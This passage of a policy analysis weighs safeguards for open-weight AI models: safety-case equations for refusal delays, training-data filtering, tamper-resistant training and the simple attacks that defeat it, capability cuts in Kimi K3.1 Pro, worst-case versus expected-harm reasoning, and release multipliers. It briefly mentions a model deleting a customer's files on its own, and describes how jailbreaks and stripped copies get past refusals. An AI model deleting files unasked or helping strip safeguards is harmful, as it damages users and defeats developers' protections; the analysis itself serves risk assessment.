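A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example by Clymer and colleagues, whose formula for yearly harm appears earlier, shows how a developer might measure several layers of safeguards together. Their imaginary developer uses refusals, filters and account bans, checks users' identities, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and fixes those weaknesses every day.

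When paid testers measure the delay, the developer lets them keep their accounts during the main test, because testers who kept losing accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses in the other safeguards. The developer then adds the delay that each ban would have caused, which a second group of testers measures by trying to get around the identity checks.

These measurements go into an equation that links a novice's chances with and without safeguards:

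p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

Here r is the number of harmful requests the model has fulfilled, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting around the safeguards for those requests. Each p is the chance of success after the time in brackets. The equation means that the same answers give a novice the same chance of success, but safeguards make them take longer to get, as in the earlier example of a 60-day delay.

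How much the delay lowers risk depends on how quickly people give up. Suppose the number still trying halves every 30 days. With a 60-day delay, a quarter of the people who would otherwise have got all the answers they needed still get them. If bans account for 30 of the 60 days, removing them would double the number who succeed. A trick that defeats every safeguard would remove the whole delay and quadruple that number.

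Measuring time also avoids a misleading feature of refusal rates. Bengio and colleagues' update reports that, for models released up to July 2025, attackers using specially designed prompts got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have succeeded about 7 percent of the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50). A developer could then truthfully report that its model stops 93 percent of such attempts, even though about half of the attackers who try ten times succeed.

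The safety case also needs several claims that testing alone can't establish. The testers must be at least as skilled as the novices they represent, and their requests must resemble those novices would make. The model must also have no way to raise the risk above the developer's limit other than by helping novices through the route under study. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works poorly when there are many routes to harm or when a few answers are enough to cause harm, since the developer may not have time to respond.

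The equation also shows why open-weight models are harder to protect. An attacker using a hosted model may have to spend more time on each new request. Someone who downloads a copy with its safeguards removed spends one afternoon on it, and E(r) stays about the same no matter how many requests they then make.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing refusals does less harm if the model knows little that is dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. Another version, for the final stage, used a small AI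 model to check the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary models on questions about the missing subject and about as well on unrelated ones. The researchers wanted to test knowledge rather than test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original multiple-choice exam, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

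They then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering could therefore protect against both deliberate removal and accidental damage by companies that fine-tune a model for ordinary work.

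A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the researchers gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, so each defence covered a weakness in the other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find such a passage could also read it without the model's help, which limits how much the model adds.

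These were small models, and the questions tested knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that filtering can durably keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but not narrower scientific topics or simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the OpenAI model discussed earlier. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, since both require much of the same knowledge. A developer may discover that a filter has failed only after a long training run, and then have to start again.

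### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers can also use tamper-resistant training to try to make a model keep refusing after someone fine-tunes it. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model already has. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

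*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests whether an attacker can get around two tamper-resistant methods, TAR and SEAM, by simple means that involve no fine-tuning. TAR simulates malicious fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM makes malicious fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one set of harmful requests.

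| Version of the model | Harmful responses before the attack | After the most effective single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% |

The attacks worked because the dangerous knowledge was still in the weights. A defence against one way of reaching that knowledge doesn't necessarily protect against another. Kuo and colleagues also developed additional training against these attacks, but it reduced the attacks' success by only 10 to 20 percent.

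The results still give some support to the fourth reply. The same attack produced harmful responses from the ordinary model 85 percent of the time and from the one with TAR 26 percent, so TAR blocked many requests even though it failed by its own standard. That advantage may not be reliable, because on another set of requests the paper gives TAR's failure rate as 33 percent in one place and 77 percent in another. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if any of 96 variations worked. This exaggerates what a single attempt would achieve, though ten well-chosen variations were about 85 percent as effective as all 96.

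*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make removing them sufficiently burdensome. Raising the cost of removal from $50 to $50,000 would stop most hobbyists from making copies without safeguards. But it would not reduce the number of people who have such a copy if anyone who paid shared theirs.

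### Lowering capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reduced a model's dangerous capability before publishing its weights. The company had reason not to rely on refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in British and American government tests, the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations.

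While training its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that it was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Each version had three attempts to break into recent versions of real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives their scores, along with one for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

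| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Maier calls this a rare with-and-without comparison and considers the effect modest. Without the cuts, the score would have risen 57.2 percentage points from Kimi K3's. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

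The cuts look more useful when we consider what attackers could already get. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The uncut version would have scored above DeepSeek's model on this test, but the released version scored below it. Attackers could still use DeepSeek's model, so the cuts probably did more to keep the release from adding to the danger than to reduce the danger that already existed.

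Unlike a refusal, a gap in a model's skills also affects people with stripped copies. In the worked example, misuse costs $100 million a year without safeguards. The cuts reduced tasks solved by about 10.5 percent (9.5 ÷ 90.5). If attackers' success fell by the same proportion, the cuts alone would save $10.5 million, however many people had a stripped copy. Refusals alone would save $72 million if 20 percent of the people who intend harm had one. The cuts would save more than the refusals only if that share exceeded about 88 percent. A test score is a crude guide to real attacks, but the comparison shows why a developer might want both safeguards.

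It isn't clear how hard it would be to restore the missing hacking skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the company cut material only from the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered data. The model also kept its general coding ability, which would make it easier to retrain for hacking.

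### Whether a weak layer breeds false confidence

A safeguard can do harm if people trust it too much. A provider might spend less on filters because its model refuses well, or a company might give an agent too much access.

Suppose a new layer lets through a share *a* of harmful attempts, and people respond by letting the other layers become *k* times as leaky. If the layers are independent, the number of successful attacks is *a* × *k* times what it would have been without the new layer, so the layer helps only if *a* × *k* is less than 1. Refusals that let through 10 percent of attempts would still help unless the other layers became ten times as leaky. In the worked example with 20 percent of ill-intentioned users on stripped copies, refusals let through 28 percent of attempts overall, so the other layers could become about 3.6 times as leaky before the benefit disappeared. If 90 percent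 had stripped copies, refusals would let through 91 percent, and a 10 percent increase in the other layers' leakiness would cancel the benefit.

The objection is therefore weak for most hosted models but serious for popular open-weight ones. Tse and colleagues warn that the methods used to test safeguards can make them seem more durable than they are. For example, an assessor who tested TAR and SEAM only against fine-tuning would have missed the attacks in Kuo and colleagues' results that need fewer resources. It would help to test against a wider range of attacks and to report a model's risk with and without each safeguard, so that readers can see how much the risk depends on that safeguard.

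False confidence in refusals does the most damage when it leads a developer to publish weights that it would otherwise have kept private. Refusals that stop a few attempts in 100 don't make up for the attempts that the release makes possible. A developer can avoid this mistake by deciding whether to publish as if everyone who intends harm will have a copy with the refusals removed. It can still train the released version to refuse.

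Training a model to refuse dangerous requests has drawbacks. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests too, and Kuo and colleagues found that tamper-resistant training generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. For a small model with little dangerous knowledge, that loss in usefulness could outweigh the benefit of making its refusals harder to remove.

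## When the worst case should decide

An expected-harm calculation and a worst-case rule can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The worst-case rule suits the decision to publish a model. Some of the disagreement over refusals probably arises because people also use that rule to decide how to train the model.

### No credit for refusals

In the worked example, refusals save $72 million a year when t, the share of people intending harm who have a stripped copy, is 20 percent. If an assessor assumes the worst about access and sets t at 100 percent, refusals save nothing, however well the released model refuses.

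This is a mild form of worst-case reasoning, because the assessor still estimates how many people intend harm and how often they succeed. The strict form, which decision theorists call maximin, ignores those probabilities too. Its best-known formulation, by the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. By that standard, a model that gives one person a tiny chance of causing a disaster is as bad as one that gives a thousand people a good chance of causing the same disaster.

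The mild form is a reasonable guess about the facts for a popular open-weight model that runs on a home computer. The strict form needs a separate justification because it ignores information that the assessor may have.

### A catastrophe that refusals can't stop

Suppose the model in the example could also help a few very capable attackers cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. All of them have stripped copies, so refusals make no difference to them. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year, it adds $100 million to the expected harm. The total is $209.5 million without refusals and $137.5 million with them, so refusals cut it by 34 percent.

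| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Total without refusals | Total with refusals | Saving | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $109.5 million | $37.5 million | $72 million | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $119.5 million | $47.5 million | $72 million | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $209.5 million | $137.5 million | $72 million | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,109.5 million | $1,037.5 million | $72 million | 6.5% |

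Refusals save $72 million a year in every row, but their share of the total falls from about two thirds to about one fifteenth. Someone who thinks the catastrophe fairly likely can therefore truthfully call refusals a minor matter, even though the amount they save is the same.

### Whether to release and how to train

The decision to release depends on the total expected harm. Suppose that publishing the weights would bring benefits worth $500 million a year. With or without refusals, the benefits exceed the expected harm if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and fall short of it if the chance is 1 in 1,000. Refusals could change the decision only if the benefits were between $137.5 million and $209.5 million in the first case, or between $1,037.5 million and $1,109.5 million in the second. Outside those ranges, the developer needs to know how likely the catastrophe is.

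Once a developer has decided to release the model, the question of how to train it is different. If K is the expected cost of the catastrophe, the value of refusals is

(K + $109.5 million) − (K + $37.5 million) = $72 million.

K cancels out, so if the refusal training costs $10 million a year, including the annoyance of refused harmless requests, it is worth doing whatever K is. A developer who also set t at 100 percent for this decision would skip the training and lose a net $62 million a year.

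K cancels out only if refusals have no effect on the catastrophe. If they prevented a tenth of a 1 in 1,000 risk, perhaps because one of the attackers never found a stripped copy, they would save another $100 million in expected losses. But if the refusals gave a developer false confidence that tipped it into publishing, they would have helped cause the whole $1,037.5 million.

Tse and colleagues write that the relevant question is often which release channel to use, not whether to release. Worst-case reasoning is most useful for comparing these channels, because they differ in whether the developer can still act if its estimates turn out wrong.

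### Reasons to let the worst case decide

A developer can't take back published weights. Suppose a model has an undiscovered ability that creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe for each year people can use it. If the provider of a hosted model discovers the problem after a month and switches it off, the expected loss is about $83 million. If people keep using open-weight copies for ten years, it is about $10 billion. This is a strong reason to be more careful with open weights, but it still relies on probabilities, so irreversibility doesn't by itself require a switch to maximin. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take a position between expected loss and maximin, favouring a larger safety margin when the harm is irreversible.

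Maximin has more appeal when nobody knows the probabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks but gives no figure for biological attacks, because the evidence was too thin. Large biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no historical rate to work from, and no accepted test covers every stage of carrying one out.

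An assessor who is unsure of a probability can average over the plausible values. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 seem equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and the expected cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe is $505 million. Nearly all of that comes from the pessimistic estimate. An expected-harm calculation is therefore already influenced more by the worse possibilities, and assessors who report only their best guess will often understate the risk.

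Intelligent opponents are another reason to consider the worst case. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 of 100 methods of attack. If people tried methods at random, it would fail 1 percent of the time. But an attacker who finds the one method that works can use it every time and tell others about it. The spread of stripped models fits this pattern. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it makes sense to prepare for the opponent's best move.

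But most criminals aren't trying to do as much harm as possible. A fraudster wants money and will choose whatever is cheap and unlikely to lead to arrest, so the most harmful use of a model is a poor prediction of what fraudsters will do with it. It is a better prediction of what a group that wants to kill as many people as it can will do. When a model deletes a customer's files on its own, no opponent is involved, though a flaw shared by many copies can still do a lot of damage at once.

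John Rawls gave the best-known account of when maximin is reasonable in *A Theory of Justice*. He described three conditions: the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome, and the other options could lead to unacceptable ones. Rawls later treated the first condition as less important than the other two. Stephen Gardiner, who adapted the argument to environmental threats, added that the feared outcome must be a realistic possibility.

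These conditions fit when a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that can meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. The probability of harm is very uncertain, the possible outcome is intolerable, and the developer can still offer the model as a hosted service. The conditions don't fit a small model whose worst realistic use is writing a more convincing phishing email. They fit less well if keeping the weights private would also do serious harm, for instance because hospitals in a poor country could use the model only on their own computers.

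### Where worst-case reasoning fails

The worst-case rule can't rank models that have the same worst case. Suppose two open-weight models could each help someone cause the $1 trillion catastrophe, but the chance that an unaltered copy does something harmful in a year is 1 in 100,000 for the first model and 1 in 10,000 for the second. With 9.5 million unaltered deployments of each, the first model's copies cause $9.5 million of harm a year and the second's cause $95 million, yet the rule treats the models as equal. Comparing the next-worst outcome, and then the one after that, doesn't break the tie, because both models could produce all the same outcomes and differ only in how often they do.

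Maximin can also forbid things that almost everyone accepts. Someone who applied it strictly would never have a knee operation, because a few patients die under anaesthetic and a sore knee isn't fatal. Koessler and colleagues argue similarly that an AI threshold that ignores likelihood will be too restrictive. In practice, people who use worst-case reasoning still take likelihood into account when they decide which adversary to consider. In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars, not the resources of a major government.

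Withholding a model also has a worst case. If a pandemic could cost $1 trillion and researchers might have used the model to find a treatment, then both publishing and withholding could end in a $1 trillion loss. Maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even if one loss is a thousand times as likely as the other. Choosing between them requires estimating probabilities.

Similar disputes surround the precautionary principle in environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to act. Carter and Peterson, two philosophers, analyse the principle as a decision rule that requires action under certain conditions, including one about the damage and one about the state of knowledge.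 Such a rule is less extreme than maximin, because a merely imaginable disaster doesn't have to trigger it.

Peterson argued that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so can't be used to select an action. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes three of the argument's premises. If this reply succeeds, a precautionary rule can be coherent, though it may still be a bad rule. Besides irrationality, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the objections that such principles can't guide decisions and that they are redundant. The redundancy objection has some force here, because an expected-harm calculation that includes irreversibility and averages over uncertain probabilities will often lead to the same caution.

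### Risk thresholds

A developer or regulator can set a risk threshold, a limit on the amount of risk it will accept. Koessler and colleagues distinguish this from a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which a model counts as too dangerous. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Risk thresholds directly address what people care about, but they are harder to check because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

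Other industries express acceptable risk in numbers. The American aviation regulator requires that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants in its discussions saw difficulties in setting similar limits for advanced AI. Aircraft makers can draw on engineering tests and the records of millions of flights, while AI developers have to consider models that are replaced within months and attackers who change their methods.

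Koessler and colleagues also discuss a Dutch safety rule under which the acceptable probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. To apply the same idea to money, suppose a society tolerates a $1 billion loss once in 100 years. If it cared only about the average loss, it would tolerate a $1 trillion loss once in 100,000 years. Under the squared rule, it would tolerate one only once in 100 million years. Under maximin, it would never tolerate one. The squared rule gives extra weight to catastrophes and still distinguishes a remote danger from a likely one. The catastrophe in the example has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, which would exceed even the most lenient of these limits.

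There is no agreement on where to set limits for AI. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts and held a public consultation in 2024 because it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

### A multiplier for how a developer releases a model

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common method for AI companies. It adapts Murray and colleagues' risk model to estimate how much harm AI adds through cyberattacks, then multiplies the result by a number that depends on how people get access to the model. The table gives their figures for a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

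| How people get access | Multiplier | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Hosted service open to the public | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Hosted service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Hosted service for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Where the multiplier is given as a range, its value depends on the attacker. Vetting keeps out nearly all amateurs, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company. Filters are also assumed to work somewhat better against the most sophisticated attackers than against amateurs.

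Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk. To bring the added harm down to $1 billion, safeguards on a hosted model would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5 percent of what the public service allows (1 ÷ 67.9). The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up many small attacks over a year.

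The multiplier for open weights is 2 for every kind of attacker, however the released model behaves, so an open-weight model that refuses nearly every harmful request gets the same result as an equally capable one that refuses nothing. The method is based on expected harm, but for open weights it includes a worst-case assumption about refusals. To take refusals into account, an assessor would have to let the multiplier vary with the share of attackers who have copies with the refusals removed.

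Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers rest on little evidence. They call the multipliers "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses. They put the cost of cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result rises or falls with this figure. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the added harm from the common, less sophisticated attacks, the estimate for a public service would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

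The estimate also hardly depends on the capability it is supposed to assess. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts. By the same method, a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year through a public service, about 50 times the $1 billion reference. Most of the total comes from assumptions about phishing and other common attacks. The method is therefore more useful for comparing ways of releasing one model than for comparing models.

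Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold as the trigger for stronger safeguards, and don't intend the dollar figures to determine releases. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. They add a statistical check to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but the lower confidence limit they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so a single success would still be enough. This is a cautious trigger, and a model's refusals don't count in its favour. Safeguards are considered afterwards, when the developer has to show that its way of releasing the model reduces attackers' access far enough.

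### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a six-step method for estimating it for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor describes the threat, the existing risk and the defences against it, then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete.

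In their own examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, and once someone had published a tuned version, others needed little skill to use it and could run it on an ordinary laptop or phone. The judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024 and can't be applied to current models. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues could cite a system of AI agents that had found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

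The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose existing open-weight models already create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe, and a new release raises it to 1.1 in 10,000. The release adds $10 million a year to the expected harm, which is then $110 million a year higher than in a world without open-weight models of this kind. A developer will prefer to compare against the world just before the release, because that isolates the effect of its own decision. But if 20 releases in a row each raised the chance by 10 percent, the chance would end up 6.7 times as high, at about 1 in 1,500. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation, as the gpt-oss study did.

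One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological capability, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so later releases by competitors don't make the test easier to pass. Another is to limit total risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. They also recommend periodically reviewing whether the accumulated capability of open models has changed the point at which release is acceptable.

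Kapoor and colleagues note that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse. A release can reduce the harm that comes from models' own conduct. Suppose the unaltered copies in the worked example replace a rival model that is twice as likely to do something harmful. The rival would have caused $19 million of accidental harm a year and the new model causes $9.5 million, so the release prevents $9.5 million a year. That benefit comes entirely from the new model's better dispositions and would be the same if the two models had identical ceilings.
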